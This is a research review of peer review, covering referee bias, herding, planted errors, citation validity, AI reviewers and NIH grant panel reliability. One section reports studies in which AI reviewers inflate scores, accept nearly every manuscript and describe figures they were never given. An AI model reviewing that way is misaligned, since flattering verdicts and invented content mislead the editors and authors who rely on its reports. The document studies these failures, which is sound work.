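A referee's own knowledge can affect a verdict as much as the author's name. Boudreau, Guinan, Lakhani and Riedl studied this in *Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier* (2016), using a competition for small research grants at a large university. The proposals were short, anonymous and all related to endocrine disease. The team assigned evaluators at random from a broad pool of medical researchers, whereas a funder would normally pick the best-matched experts.

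The researchers measured how close an evaluator was to a proposal by comparing the standard medical keywords a librarian had given the proposal with the keywords on the evaluator's own publications. Because each evaluator scored many proposals and each proposal had many evaluators, the researchers could adjust for harsh evaluators and weak proposals, then test whether evaluators were harsher than usual on proposals close to their own work.

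Evaluators whose expertise was closest to a proposal's topic gave scores 0.86 points lower than the most distant evaluators did, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.2 to 1.5. For comparison, scores for the same proposal had a standard deviation of 1.7. In a simulation, using only the closest experts moved proposals by more than 30 places in the ranking.

The researchers think that close experts give harsher scores because they notice more flaws. Self-interest is another possible explanation, but it should make the scores more scattered, as some experts mark down rivals and others favor allies, and the researchers found no extra scatter. If close experts do notice more flaws, their harsh scores may be better informed, but a funder still can't fairly compare a proposal that close experts reviewed with one that distant experts reviewed.

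The researchers measured novelty as the share of a proposal's keyword pairs that had never appeared together in the biomedical literature. Scores rose with a little novelty and fell sharply for the most novel proposals. Close and distant evaluators reacted to novelty in the same way. The evidence on novelty is weaker than the evidence on closeness, because nobody can randomly assign novelty to a proposal. The most novel proposals may have scored low because they were worse, although the pattern held after many statistical controls.

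An experiment can, however, vary whether a paper's results agree with a referee's views. Mahoney (1977), in *Publication Prejudices*, gave 75 referees manuscripts with identical methods but different results. The referees judged the manuscript more harshly when the results contradicted their own theoretical views. A surprising result may be a good reason to doubt a study, but the referees also gave lower ratings to the methods, which were the same in every version.

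### Referees move towards one another

Referees often see each other's reviews before they settle on a final score. In a study cited by Huang, Gao and colleagues found that a referee's final score at a language-processing conference depended mostly on the referee's first score and its distance from the other referees' scores. Huang also cites Kargaran and colleagues, who found that disagreement among ICLR reviewers fell by about 9–10% after authors replied. Neither study can show whether referees changed their scores because they heard a good argument or because they didn't want to stand out.

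Lane and colleagues (2022) tested whether reviewers change their scores when they see other reviewers' scores but not their arguments. The experiment, which Boudreau describes, took place in two research competitions at Harvard Medical School, with 97 proposals and 369 reviewers. After scoring a proposal, reviewers saw a range of scores, such as 2–5, that the researchers had invented but attributed to other reviewers. Reviewers who saw lower scores reduced their own by 0.75 points on average, and those who saw higher scores raised theirs by 0.43, on scales of eight or nine points. Reviewers moved away from the invented scores in only 2 of 761 cases. In a small control group that saw only their own scores again, nobody changed their scores.

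Lane and colleagues concluded that reviewers give more weight to criticism than to praise, which would put risky new ideas at a disadvantage. But a reviewer who has already scored a proposal highly has little room to raise the score. Among reviewers who started with a 4, 5 or 6, scores fell by an average of 0.62 after criticism and rose by an average of 0.56 after praise, and the difference in size is too small to distinguish from zero.

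Reviewers can have good reason to move their scores towards those of competent colleagues, but this makes the scores harder for an editor to interpret. Suppose three reviewers give a paper 3, 5 and 7, then read each other's scores and change their own to 4, 5 and 6. The average is still 5 and they have found nothing new, but they appear to agree more because the range of scores has halved.

Two studies suggest that discussion does little to make separate groups of reviewers agree with each other. *A Large Scale Randomized Controlled Trial on Herding in Peer-Review Discussions* (Stelmakh, Rastogi and colleagues, 2020) cites an experiment by Hofer and colleagues in which pairs of reviewers discussed the quality of medical care. Discussion increased agreement within each pair but not between pairs. In Finland, Fogelholm and colleagues had two panels assess the same 65 grant proposals. Boudreau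 reports that agreement between the panels' scores after discussion had a kappa of 0.23, the same as when the reviewers' earlier scores were simply averaged. The study was small, so it could have missed a moderate benefit from discussion.

Stelmakh and colleagues tested whether the first person to speak in a discussion has too much influence. They chose 1,544 papers at the 2020 machine-learning conference ICML that looked borderline and had reviewers who disagreed. For a random half, they asked the most favourable reviewer to open the discussion and then the least favourable to join in. For the other half, they reversed the order. Many reviewers did as requested, and the most favourable one spoke first on 53% of papers in the first group and 9% in the second.

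If reviewers followed the first speaker, a favourable opening should have made acceptance more likely. The conference accepted 21% of the papers with a favourable opening and 25% of the others, a difference that could easily be chance. The 95% confidence interval runs from 8 points lower to 1 point higher, so any benefit from a favourable opening was probably tiny. In both groups, the reviewers' scores moved closer together while the average hardly changed, which suggests that they compromised.

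This doesn't rule out herding in other settings. The ICML reviewers had already written their own reviews and could read everyone else's, so the first speaker told them little new. Earlier studies of group discussions found that the first proposal carried extra weight. But some of those studies let people choose when to speak, so the first speakers may have had more influence because they were more assertive, not because they went first.

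### What 52 field experiments add up to

Boudreau's review covers 52 experiments at real journals, conferences and funding agencies. One pattern is that pay, deadlines, training and checklists change reviewers' behavior much more than their decisions.

There is good evidence that shorter deadlines and cash rewards speed up reviews. In an experiment with 3,397 invitations at the *Journal of Public Economics*, shortening the deadline from six weeks to four cut the median time for a review from 48 days to 36. A $100 reward for meeting the deadline cut it to 27. At *Critical Care Medicine*, an offer of $250 raised the share of invitations that led to a review from 42% to 50%, with no visible change in the quality of reviews. But Boudreau found only these two published field experiments on incentives.

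Even intensive training has done little to improve reviews. One journal gave some new reviewers a personal mentor for their first three reviews. Editors later rated their reviews 3.5 out of 5, compared with 3.4 for reviewers without a mentor. The trial involved only 50 reviewers and, like most training studies, measured how much editors liked the reviews, not whether the verdicts were right. Trials of checklists mostly measured whether papers reported their methods more completely, and the gains were small or absent.

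Other changes to the procedure clearly change verdicts. Lane and colleagues shifted scores by showing reviewers a few invented scores attributed to other reviewers, and Huber and colleagues reduced the rejection rate from 65% to 23% by changing which author's name reviewers saw. Boudreau's pattern holds for attempts to make reviewers work faster or more carefully, but not for changes to what they know about the author or about each other's opinions.

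Boudreau also argues that verdicts depend heavily on who the reviewers are. The main evidence is the 2016 experiment on closeness, which Boudreau co-wrote and which covers one competition at one university. A trial at three medical journals is consistent with this. Editors tried to add a librarian or other specialist in literature searches as an extra reviewer for a random half of 400 papers that reviewed existing research. At the first decision, the journals rejected 13.8 percentage points more of these papers than of the other half. The specialists' knowledge may explain the difference, but any extra reviewer might have found more reasons to reject.

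The last pattern is that peer review is better at filtering out poor work than at ranking good work, though much of the evidence for this is less convincing than it looks. At NeurIPS in 2021, a second committee was much less likely to overturn a rejection than an acceptance. But committees accepting the same share of papers at random would have overturned 23% of rejections and 77% of acceptances. The real committees overturned about a third fewer of each, so their rejections were more consistent than their acceptances only because they rejected most papers.

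High rejection rates are also weak evidence that peer review works. Boudreau cites an experiment in which reviewers missed most of the errors planted in a paper, but only 15 of 203 recommended accepting it. In another experiment, researchers sent an already published *Nature* paper to 308 biomedical journals, and only four accepted it. A journal that rejected every submission would do better on both tests. When journals turned down the papers that Peters and Ceci resubmitted, many readers took the rejections as a sign that peer review had failed.

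In the experiment by Pleskac and colleagues, reviewers who saw authors' names and reviewers who didn't agreed less about the stronger abstracts. The two groups' average scores had a correlation of about 0.45 among the lower-rated abstracts and 0.19 among the higher-rated ones. The NeurIPS committees also agreed little better than chance on which papers deserved a spotlight or an oral presentation. Range restriction may explain part of the difference between the two correlations, because correlations tend to be lower among items that vary less. But if the best submissions are close in quality, ranking them in the wrong order also does less harm.

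## What editors choose and what referees miss

Referees only advise. An editor decides whether a paper goes to referees, who they will be and what to do with their reports. At selective journals, editors turn down most papers without sending them out for review, which is called a *desk rejection*. A team led by Sam Zhang analysed more than 110,000 papers submitted to *Science* and *Science Advances* between 2015 and 2020. According to the University of Vermont, editors desk-rejected about 80% of submissions to *Science* and over 70% of submissions to *Science Advances*.

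If a paper passes the editor's first screening, the editor invites a few specialists to review it, then rejects it, accepts it or asks for revisions. Like an area chair at NeurIPS, the editor can overrule the referees, and may reject a paper they all liked if it doesn't suit the journal's readers.

Editors at the two *Science* journals can see who wrote each paper. The journals accepted 11.6% of papers from the most prestigious institutions and 3.4% from the least prestigious. Editors sent papers from elite institutions to review more often, but those papers were also rejected more often after review. This may be because editors gave them the benefit of the doubt and sent weaker ones to review. Zhang's team couldn't test this because it had no measure of the manuscripts' quality.

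### Referees, editors and later citations

David Card and Stefano DellaVigna (2020) studied about 30,000 submissions to four leading economics journals. Economists often post drafts online before publication, so the researchers could count citations to both accepted and rejected papers. Clancy reports in *What does peer review know?* that papers with better referee recommendations were more likely to end up among the most cited. Even among rejected papers, those with better recommendations drew more citations, so publication in a famous journal can't explain the whole relationship.

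Editors followed the referees' recommendations closely. They gave extra weight to referees with strong publication records, although those referees' recommendations predicted citations no better than other referees' did.

Papers by well-published authors later drew more citations than other papers with equally good reports. Referees may hold established authors to a higher standard, so that they need a better paper to get the same report. If so, the journals turned away some of the better papers. Alternatively, the reports may have been fair and the citation counts inflated, because researchers cite well-known people more even when their papers are no better.

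Card and DellaVigna asked specialists to compare matched pairs of papers by more and less published authors. They found no sign in the answers that the well-published authors had too many citations, which favours the first reading. But specialists usually know who wrote the papers in their field, so fame may have influenced their answers too. In the experiment by Huber and colleagues, a Nobel laureate's name made referees much more lenient, which also counts against that reading, though the experiment tested only one paper.

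### The hits that three medical journals turned away

Siler, Lee and Bero (2015) followed 1,008 manuscripts submitted in 2003 and 2004 to the *Annals of Internal Medicine*, the *BMJ* and *The Lancet*. The three journals published 62 of them. Other journals later published 757 of the rest, and the remaining 189 disappeared or changed beyond recognition. Papers that referees rated higher tended to draw more citations, but the three journals had rejected the 14 most cited papers, 12 of them without review.

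The numbers don't show that editors were afraid of unconventional research, a possibility Siler raised. Of all the manuscripts, 77% were desk-rejected by at least one of the journals, so desk rejections for 12 of the 14 most cited are about what we would expect if desk rejection were unrelated to later citations. The journals published 62 of the 819 manuscripts that eventually appeared anywhere, or 7.6%. At that rate, random choice would have picked 1.1 of the 15 most cited papers on average, and the journals picked one.

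So the editors neither avoided papers that later became highly cited nor visibly favoured them. Fifteen papers are too few to say much more. Even if the most cited papers had three times the usual chance of acceptance, there would still be about an 11% chance that the journals accepted at most one of them.

These rejections delayed the papers, but Clancy notes that the highly cited ones all appeared in another journal within 500 days of first submission.

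Editors look better when papers are compared within the same journal. *The effectiveness of journals as arbiters of scientific impact* compared papers that one journal had rejected with the median paper in the journal that eventually published them. For 93% of journals, the rejected papers drew fewer citations. Both sets of papers appeared in the same journal, so its prestige can't explain the difference.

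### Why citations are a doubtful measure of quality

The most cited papers in science tend to describe widely used methods rather than great discoveries. A journal may also have good reasons to turn down a paper that others will cite. Fiona Godlee, then editor-in-chief of the *BMJ*, pointed out in response to Siler's findings that an excellent biotechnology study might not suit a journal for doctors. Acceptance by a famous journal can also raise a paper's citation count, because more people read it.

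Citations are also noisy, which makes referees look worse than they are. Suppose that referees' scores and citation counts each have a correlation of 0.5 with a paper's true quality, and that their errors are unrelated. Their correlation with each other will be only

0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25

This is close to the 0.22 that Cortes and Lawrence found among papers NeurIPS rejected. But the same result could come from excellent referees and a very poor measure, for example 0.9 × 0.28, or from poor referees and an excellent measure. Clancy doubts that noise in citations is the whole explanation, because other studies have found factors that predict citations better than referees do.

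### Errors planted in medical papers

Planted errors avoid this problem because the researchers know exactly what is wrong with the paper. In 1998 Godlee and colleagues inserted eight weaknesses into a paper that the *BMJ* was about to publish. Referees found two on average.

Schroter and colleagues (2008) ran a larger test at the same journal. They removed the authors' names from three reports of clinical trials and added nine major and five minor errors to each. According to *Keep calm and carry on*, between 418 and 522 referees reviewed each paper. They found an average of 2.6 to 3.0 of the major errors, or about a third at best.

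Several referees together will find more than one. If each referee has a 29% chance of noticing any given error, independently of the others, the probability that at least one of three notices it is

1 − 0.71³ = 0.64

In practice some errors are much easier to see than others, so referees tend to find the same ones. Suppose each referee has a 67% chance of noticing each of three of the nine errors and a 10% chance of noticing each of the other six. The average referee still finds 2.6, but three referees together find only about half of the nine.

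Schroter and colleagues randomly assigned some referees to a workshop or a self-teaching package, and the training made little difference. *Problems with Peer Review Shine a Light on Gaps in Scientific Training* notes that editors give higher ratings to reviews by people with a background in statistics or epidemiology, so a journal may gain more by hiring a statistician than by running a course. *Why training and specialization is needed for peer review* suggests that it may be too late to teach researchers by the time they start reviewing.

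Referees in machine learning may be no more thorough. *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* cites an experiment at a major conference in which only one of 79 reviews caught an inserted flaw.

### The same test for AI reviewers

Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, planted 357 errors in 30 papers, half in astrophysics and half in machine learning. All the papers were newer than the training data of the AI models they tested. The errors were misquoted sources, wrong numbers, faulty mathematics and general problems such as a conclusion that contradicts the abstract. They ranged from subtle (a decimal that differs slightly between the abstract and the main text) to blatant (percentages that add up to more than 100).

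Each AI reviewer read a clean copy of every paper and three altered copies, nearly all of which contained four errors. The researchers gave the models either a one-sentence request for a referee's report or 978 lines of instructions. They also tested Claude Code, an agent that can run programs and download papers, and their own system, Skepthical, which combines several companies' models. Skepthical must check claims about other papers against those papers and check numbers by running code.

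| Reviewer | Errors found, astrophysics | Errors found, machine learning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, short prompt | 60.5% | 63.9% |
| GPT-5.5, long prompt | 61.3% | 81.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.7, short prompt | 36.7% | 43.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.7, long prompt | 53.3% | 72.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, short prompt | 11.9% | 11.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, long prompt | 37.3% | 51.1% |
| Claude Code, long prompt | 61.0% | 73.3% |
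| Skepthical | 70.6% | 76.7% |
| OpenReviewer-8B | 1.1% | 1.7% |

OpenReviewer-8B was trained to write like a referee on about 79,000 conference reviews, but it found almost nothing. It is a small model, and a larger one with the same training might do better.

Instructions made a large difference to what the systems found. With the short prompt, Claude Code read the astrophysics papers and replied. With the long one, it also wrote and ran programs to check the numbers, and the share of errors it found rose from 28.8% to 61.0%. Even then, it never downloaded a cited paper, although it could have. Skepthical, which had to read the cited papers, found 46.7% of the citation errors in astrophysics, while no other system found more than 26.7%. It had no such advantage in machine learning, probably because the models already knew that literature well.

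Zubeldia and colleagues measured false alarms as the share of criticisms of the clean copies that were clearly wrong. In astrophysics, GPT-5.5's rate was 8.7% with the short prompt and 3.4% with the long one, while Claude Opus 4.7's rates were 1.0% and 5.2%. Skepthical's rate was 2.8% in astrophysics and 4.0% in machine learning. The three models with the long prompt did worse in machine learning, at 11.5% to 22.7%. Mathematical criticisms were the least reliable, and 67% of those about the machine-learning papers were false. A low false-alarm rate is not enough to make a reviewer useful. Gemini with the short prompt had a rate of only 3.5% in machine learning, but it missed almost nine in ten errors.

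These results don't show that AI reviewers beat the *BMJ*'s referees, because no human took the same test and the errors were of different kinds. Also, other AI models decided which errors each review had found, and a person checked their decisions for only one paper.

*Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* (2026) found that AI reviewers failed to detect errors, gave inflated scores and described figures they had not received. Zubeldia and colleagues found a gap of about 50 percentage points between models given the same prompt, so a test of a few models is weak evidence about the rest.

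### AI reviewers that rarely say no

Verma and Landrum (2026), in *All Accept, No Reject*, had six OpenAI models review 137 manuscripts. o3 and GPT-5 accepted manuscripts at close to the human rate of about 67%, while the other four accepted more than 98%.

A conference could correct for leniency by taking only the highest-scoring papers, if the scores rank the papers sensibly. Fichtl, Ellinger and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Peer Review Across Research Communities*, tested this on 50 papers submitted to ICLR 2026. Human reviewers gave an average score of 4.3, GPT-5 gave 6.8, and two open models, Llama 4 and Qwen3, gave 7.9. GPT-5's scores correlated at 0.62 with the average human score, about the same as the correlation between the two NeurIPS committees in 2021, although a sample of 50 leaves a wide margin of error. The open models' scores barely correlated with the human ones, so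 moving the threshold wouldn't help.

Results on final decisions are worse. *Comparative Evaluation of LLM-Based Review Paradigms for Academic Paper Quality Assessment* (2026) found that, at ICLR's real acceptance rate, only one AI method matched the conference's decisions more often than rejecting every paper would have, and by just 0.3 percentage points. A second human committee might not have beaten that baseline either. At NeurIPS in 2021, the two committees agreed on 77.0% of papers, while rejecting everything would have matched one committee's decisions 77.3% of the time on average. On kappa, which is a fairer comparison, the best AI method reached 0.11 and the NeurIPS committees reached 0.35.

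AI models have similar trouble judging ideas. Bao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Contemporary AI lacks the imagination to diverge or negate in science*, asked thousands of scientists to rate hypotheses that AI had generated from the scientists' own papers, then had three AI models rate the same hypotheses. The models' ratings clustered a little above the middle of the scale, even when the researchers encouraged extreme scores, and their correlation with the scientists' ratings never exceeded 0.35. The scientists preferred ideas that resembled their own, so they were not neutral judges. Bao and colleagues also trained a small model on the scientists' ratings. When it predicted which of two ideas a scientist would rate higher, it was right 62% to 69% of the time, depending on the field and the quality being rated.

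### Finding a fault and judging importance

A definite fault is hard to find but often easy to confirm. Once a referee points out that the percentages in a table add up to 104, anyone can check. An editor therefore needs only one referee to notice such a fault, although area chairs at NeurIPS rarely mentioned points that only one reviewer had raised. Nobody can check a result's importance in this way, so an editor can only weigh one opinion against another.

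Many criticisms fall in between, such as a complaint that a study needed another control group. Zubeldia and colleagues left such criticisms out, along with novelty and significance, because they generally lack a clear right answer. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) describes a test on 72 student projects in which AI agents reliably caught technical, code and data problems but missed problems of interpretation and context. Novelty can be partly checked, though. The same paper describes another test, in which a tool that searches earlier work found every exact copy of a planted earlier claim and about three-quarters of the results that were spread across several papers.

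Referees also seem to spend more effort on soundness than on importance. Clancy describes a study by Teplitskiy and Bakanic of 167 papers that the *American Sociological Review* published in the 1970s. In a sample of the reviews, only about 20% of positive comments and 6% of negative ones were about the choice of topic. The referees' scores were not significantly related to later citations.

An AI reviewer can also find many faults without singling out the ones that matter. In the study by Fichtl and colleagues, a typical GPT-5 review raised 36 points, compared with 11 in a human review. The GPT-5 review covered 46% of the human criticisms that the researchers' AI model classed as essential, and 12% of the minor ones. But when the researchers limited GPT-5 to as many criticisms as a human reviewer makes, it covered about as much as another human reviewer would. *AI Reviews Are Biased Towards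 the Appendix* (2026) reports that the latest models tend to draw their criticisms from appendices, which ICML, for example, doesn't require its reviewers to read.

### What journals and conferences allow

In May 2026 Fichtl and colleagues checked the rules at 63 leading conferences in AI and related fields and at 48 medical journals. Thirteen of the conferences banned reviewers from using AI, 32 allowed some uses and 17 had no policy. The medical journals were stricter. Twenty-eight banned AI use and 18 allowed some uses, though 15 of those 18 prohibited uploading the manuscript.

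Reviewers use AI anyway. *How Well Do LLMs Perform in Peer Review?* (2026) reports that a detector classified about 21% of ICLR 2026 reviews as entirely AI-generated. Such figures are uncertain because detectors often mistake human reviews polished with AI for AI-written ones. *On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, March 2026) announced that ICML had rejected 497 papers because an author of each had broken its rules on AI when reviewing other papers.

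ICML also ran a randomised trial of two policies. One banned reviewers from using AI at all. The other let them use it to understand a paper and polish their own text, but not to judge the paper or look for its weaknesses. The conference accepted 27.0% of papers under the ban and 26.5% under the looser policy, and average scores were almost identical. Reviews under the looser policy were 5.5% to 7% longer.

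The trial compared rules on AI use rather than reviews written with and without AI. In a survey afterwards, 22.5% of reviewers under the ban admitted using AI, and 36.5% of those under the looser policy admitted using it in ways the policy prohibited. These breaches would have hidden part of any effect. The permitted uses were also unlikely to change many verdicts.

Other conferences have let AI criticise papers or reviews. At ICLR 2025, an AI model commented on more than 20,000 reviews, and 27% of the reviewers who received comments revised their reviews. Evaluators who didn't know which version was which found the revised reviews more informative. AAAI went further in 2026 by attaching an AI review to each of 22,977 papers for decision-makers to read, according to *Disclosure Bias in AI Reviewers* (2026). By contrast, ICML's looser policy banned reviewers from asking AI to find a paper's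 weaknesses, although the planted-error tests suggest the best models are good at finding definite faults.

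## Grant panels at the US National Institutes of Health

Unlike journal referees, grant reviewers judge research that nobody has done yet. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the US government's main funder of medical research, is made up of separate institutes for areas such as cancer and neurology. In the 2025 fiscal year, it awarded $35.3 billion in grants and had more than 31,000 volunteer reviewers, according to NIH's *Fiscal Year 2025 By the Numbers* (2026). Most of the money for research projects goes through a type of grant called the R01.

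### From application to award

Suppose a biologist applies for an R01. NIH sends the application to a *study section*, a panel of scientists who review applications in one field. At least three of them write critiques, and each scores the project's likely overall impact from 1 (exceptional) to 9 (poor). NIH's *Request for Information (RFI) on Proposed Changes to Reporting Outcomes* (2026) explains that the panel then generally discusses only the half of its applications with the best average scores. The biologist's application gets a 2, a 3 and a 4, which puts it in that half.

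After the discussion, every member of the panel votes, including those who didn't write a critique. If eight members vote 2, ten vote 3 and two vote 4, the average is 2.7. NIH multiplies the average by 10, according to NIAID's *Grant stage indicator*, so the final score is 27. Many applications also get a percentile, which ranks them against the others that the same study section reviewed at its last three meetings, according to NINDS's *Scoring and Summary Statements*. This helps when some panels score more generously than others. Lower percentiles are better, so the biologist's application is at the 12th percentile if about 12% of those applications did better.

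The panel only advises. Staff at the relevant institute consider its assessment alongside the institute's priorities and budget, then propose which applications to fund. An advisory council reviews the applications again, and the institute's director decides. Until recently, about half of the institutes set a *payline*, a score or percentile that normally separated funded applications from the rest. With a payline at the 10th percentile, the biologist would probably not have received a grant.

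### New criteria, fewer awards and no paylines

Until January 2025, NIH reviewers scored five criteria: significance, investigators, innovation, approach and environment. They now give one score for the importance of the research and another for its rigour and feasibility. They still assess whether the applicants have enough expertise and resources, but don't score this. FASEB, a federation of biology societies, says in its *Washington Update* that one aim of the change was to reduce bias in favour of applicants with strong reputations.

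In November 2025, NIH (2025) announced that its institutes would stop relying on paylines, starting with the January 2026 funding round. They would instead consider the whole review, their own priorities, the applicant's career stage and the geographic spread of funding.

Grants became much harder to win. The success rate for R01s and equivalent grants fell from 21.6% in 2023 to 18.7% in 2024 and 13.0% in 2025. In 2025, applications rose by 12% and new awards fell by 22%. The Transmitter's *NIH awarded 37 percent fewer neuroscience related grants in 2025* attributes the drop in awards largely to a new policy of paying for many multi-year grants in full at the start, which leaves less money for other applicants. *NIH grant review when selection for funding is based on vibes* (DrugMonkey, 2026), a blog post by an NIH reviewer, reports that in recent years NIH had funded nearly every application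 ranked in about the top 9%, but in 2025 it did so only for the top 4%.

Panels also discuss fewer applications. A government shutdown in October 2025 left NIH with a backlog, and applications then reached record numbers. NIH's *Continuation of Modifications to Peer Review Practices* (2026) says that most panels will continue to discuss only 30–35% of applications. Panels label the middle third "competitive but not discussed", and institutes can still fund these applications. An applicant can therefore win a grant on three written reviews, without a discussion or a final score from the panel.

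### How far reviewers agree

In an early experiment at the National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds research across most of the sciences, Cole, Cole and Simon (1981) had new reviewers assess 150 proposals. They concluded that a proposal's chances depended heavily on which reviewers happened to get it. Erosheva and colleagues list a later analysis by Cicchetti (1991) of 150 NSF proposals. It found an ICC of 0.18 to 0.37 for a single reviewer, and 0.48 to 0.68 for the average of about four.

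Pier and colleagues (2018) had 43 reviewers assess 25 real R01 applications in a mock NIH review, with each reviewer reading only one or two, and found no agreement among them. The estimated intraclass correlation was zero, with a 95% confidence interval up to 0.14. The reviewers also disagreed on how to turn a given number of strengths and weaknesses into a score. But NIH had funded all 25 applications, some of them after a revision, so the reviewers never had to tell a good application from a bad one. Another paper nonetheless cited the result as support for the view that peer review is completely arbitrary.

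A larger experiment, reported in *How many reviewers are required to obtain reliable evaluations* (Forscher, Cox and colleagues, 2019), included rejected proposals. In it, 412 scientists each reviewed three of 48 R01 proposals, so each proposal got about 26 reviews. NIH had funded half of the proposals at the first attempt. The other half were the original, rejected versions of proposals that it funded after revision. The researchers replaced the applicants' names with invented ones.

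The average overall score of three reviewers had a reliability of only 0.2, and reaching 0.5 would take 12 reviewers. Both figures imply a reliability of about 0.08 for one reviewer, by the Spearman–Brown formula. Reviewers agreed even less about a project's significance, for which reaching 0.5 would take at least 17 reviewers. Forscher and colleagues also counted reviewers' words in categories such as praise and criticism. They estimated that it would take at least 86 reviewers for these counts to reach a reliability of 0.5, although word counts are a crude way to compare arguments.

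Reviewers agreed most about the investigators, with a reliability of about 0.3 for three reviewers. Forscher and colleagues suspect this is because anyone can count an applicant's publications and past grants. NIH has since stopped scoring applicants' expertise. The change may make reviewers agree less overall, but it could still make the scores more valid if reviewers were relying too much on reputation.

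These results cover only the first stage of review, before any discussion. The rejected proposals were also better than most, because all of them later won funding after revision.

### Why strong proposals can produce an agreement of zero

Erosheva and colleagues replied that range restriction could explain Pier's result. Suppose two reviewers score six proposals on the NIH scale, where 1 is best.

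| Proposal | Reviewer 1 | Reviewer 2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| B | 3 | 2 | 2.5 |
| C | 2 | 4 | 3 |
| D | 4 | 6 | 5 |
| E | 7 | 6 | 6.5 |
| F | 7 | 9 | 8 |

The variance between the two scores for the same proposal is 2 for A, C, D and F and 0.5 for B and E, or 1.5 on average. The six proposals' averages have a variance of 5.8. Some of that is noise, because an average of two scores still contains half the variance of a single score, or 0.75. Subtracting it leaves 5.05 for real differences between proposals:

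ICC = 5.05 / (5.05 + 1.5) = 0.77

Now suppose the funder releases the scores of only the three winners, A, B and C. The variance between scores for the same proposal is still 1.5, so the reviewers are as noisy as before. But the variance of the three averages is only 0.25, less than the 0.75 expected from noise alone, so the estimate for real differences between proposals would be −0.5. A variance can't be negative, so the statistical software reports zero, and the ICC is zero as well.

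A zero estimate doesn't prove that the three proposals are equally good. With only two or three reviewers per proposal, chance can easily hide a small real difference. Using scores from another review organisation, Erosheva and colleagues assumed a small true difference between proposals and found that chance could still produce an estimate of zero.

Their list of earlier studies fits this explanation. The table below adds Forscher's results to that list and uses the Spearman–Brown formula to convert every figure to the reliability of three reviewers' average score.

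| Funder | Proposals in the study | ICC, one reviewer | ICC, three reviewers |
|---|---|---|---|
| NSF | 150, full range | 0.18–0.37 | 0.40–0.64 |
| Austrian Science Fund | 8,329, full range | 0.26 | 0.51 |
| NIH | 2,076, full range | 0.34 | 0.61 |
| Australian Research Council | 2,331, weakest 22% removed | 0.15–0.17 | 0.35–0.38 |
| NIH, Forscher's experiment | 48, all eventually funded | 0.08 | 0.20 |
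| NIH, Pier's experiment | 25, all funded versions | 0 | 0 |

The funders also differ in their procedures and scoring scales, so range restriction may not explain all of the gap. For example, removing the names in Forscher's experiment may have lowered agreement because reviewers could no longer defer to the same reputations.

The reply answers the charge that NIH review is completely arbitrary, but it offers less reassurance to applicants near the payline. Reviewers can tell strong applications from weak ones, but an institute that funds 13% of applications must mostly choose among strong ones, where scores are least reliable. *The Influence of Peer Reviewer Expertise* similarly reports that pairs of reviewers agreed on whether to fund 81–82% of the poorer applications but only 33–35% of the top-scoring ones. As at NeurIPS, a low approval rate produces part of this gap by itself. Pairs with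 more expertise did not agree more often.

Removing harsh or erratic reviewers would not help much either. Hesselberg, Ulleberg and colleagues analysed 134,991 reviews at four Norwegian funders in *Why do reviewers disagree?* (2026). They measured how far each score was from the average for its application, and found that stable differences between reviewers explained only 3.1% of the variation in this distance. Another 24.1% was explained by some applications dividing reviewers more than others. The reviewer, the application and the funding programme together left more than half of the variation unexplained. Hand-picked specialists agreed slightly less than general panel members, although the researchers had expected them to agree more.

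### What discussion changes

Earlier studies cited in *Peer Review Evaluation Process of Marie Curie Actions*, an analysis of European Union grants, found that discussion reduced disagreement among reviewers but did not make the final score more reliable. Pier and colleagues (2017) had several mock NIH panels review the same applications. After discussion, members of the same panel agreed more, but the panels agreed less with one another.

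Discussion can bring the reviewers on each panel closer together while moving the panels further apart. Suppose three reviewers on one panel give an application 2, 3 and 5, and three on another give it 2, 4 and 5. The averages are close, at 3.3 and 3.7. In the first panel, an enthusiast persuades the others, and the scores become 2, 2 and 3. In the second, a critic persuades the others, and the scores become 4, 5 and 5. The reviewers on each panel now agree more, but the panel averages have moved apart to 2.3 and 4.7. Someone who attended only one meeting would see the reviewers converge but would not see the gap between the panels.

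Erosheva and colleagues cite three studies in which final scores were closer to the worst preliminary score than to the best. Critics may persuade the panel because they have found a real flaw that the others missed, and catching such flaws is the best reason to hold a meeting. But in the Harvard experiment, reviewers also lowered their scores in response to invented low scores, so a low score can influence reviewers even when it isn't based on a flaw.

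The full panel's vote may also look more reliable than it is. If a single NIH reviewer has a reliability of 0.34, the Spearman–Brown formula gives 0.91 for the average of 20 independent reviewers. But panels often rely heavily on the reports of the assigned reviewers. If three reviewers are assigned and the other 17 members mostly base their votes on those reports, the reliability of the final score will be closer to 0.61, the formula's result for three reviewers. An error by one of the three can affect all 20 votes.

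### Do better scores lead to better research?

Li and Agha (2015) studied more than 130,000 grants that NIH funded between 1980 and 2008, and found that those with better peer review percentile scores consistently produced more publications and citations. Many people took this as a vindication of grant review. Fang, Bowen and Casadevall (2016) reanalysed the same data and concluded that the scores were poor predictors of a grant's productivity.

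The studies differ mainly in which grants they included. Li and Agha used the whole range, including some with percentiles worse than 40, which would have almost no chance of funding today. Fang and colleagues kept the 102,740 grants at the 20th percentile or better, because paylines had seldom been more generous than that. Within this group, percentiles explained only about 1% of the variation in productivity. Grants at the 2nd percentile or better drew clearly more citations, but differences from the 3rd to the 20th were hard to see.

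Fang and colleagues also split the grants into a more cited half and a less cited half. If we picked one grant at random from each half, the more cited one would have the better percentile 54% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Of the grants with a percentile of zero, the best possible, 17% produced no citations.

Li and Agha asked whether grants with better scores are more productive on average, while Fang and colleagues asked whether scores can be used to identify the individual grants that will do well. Fang's data suggest that, even among strong applications, better scores go with more productive grants on average. Citations fell by an average of 9.6 for each percentile point by which the score worsened, or 96 over ten points, and the median grant had about 128. An average difference of that size could matter to an agency that makes thousands of awards, even though it is little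 help in predicting how any one of them will do.

Some of that difference may not reflect reviewers' judgment. Fang and colleagues point out that citations per paper roughly doubled between 1980 and 2004, while competition pushed funded grants towards better percentiles. Newer grants could therefore have both better percentiles and more citations. Li and Agha had found that the year of the grant didn't affect the relationship, which makes this explanation less likely. Institutes also tend to fund applications outside the payline late in the year and with smaller budgets, which may reduce what those grants produce.

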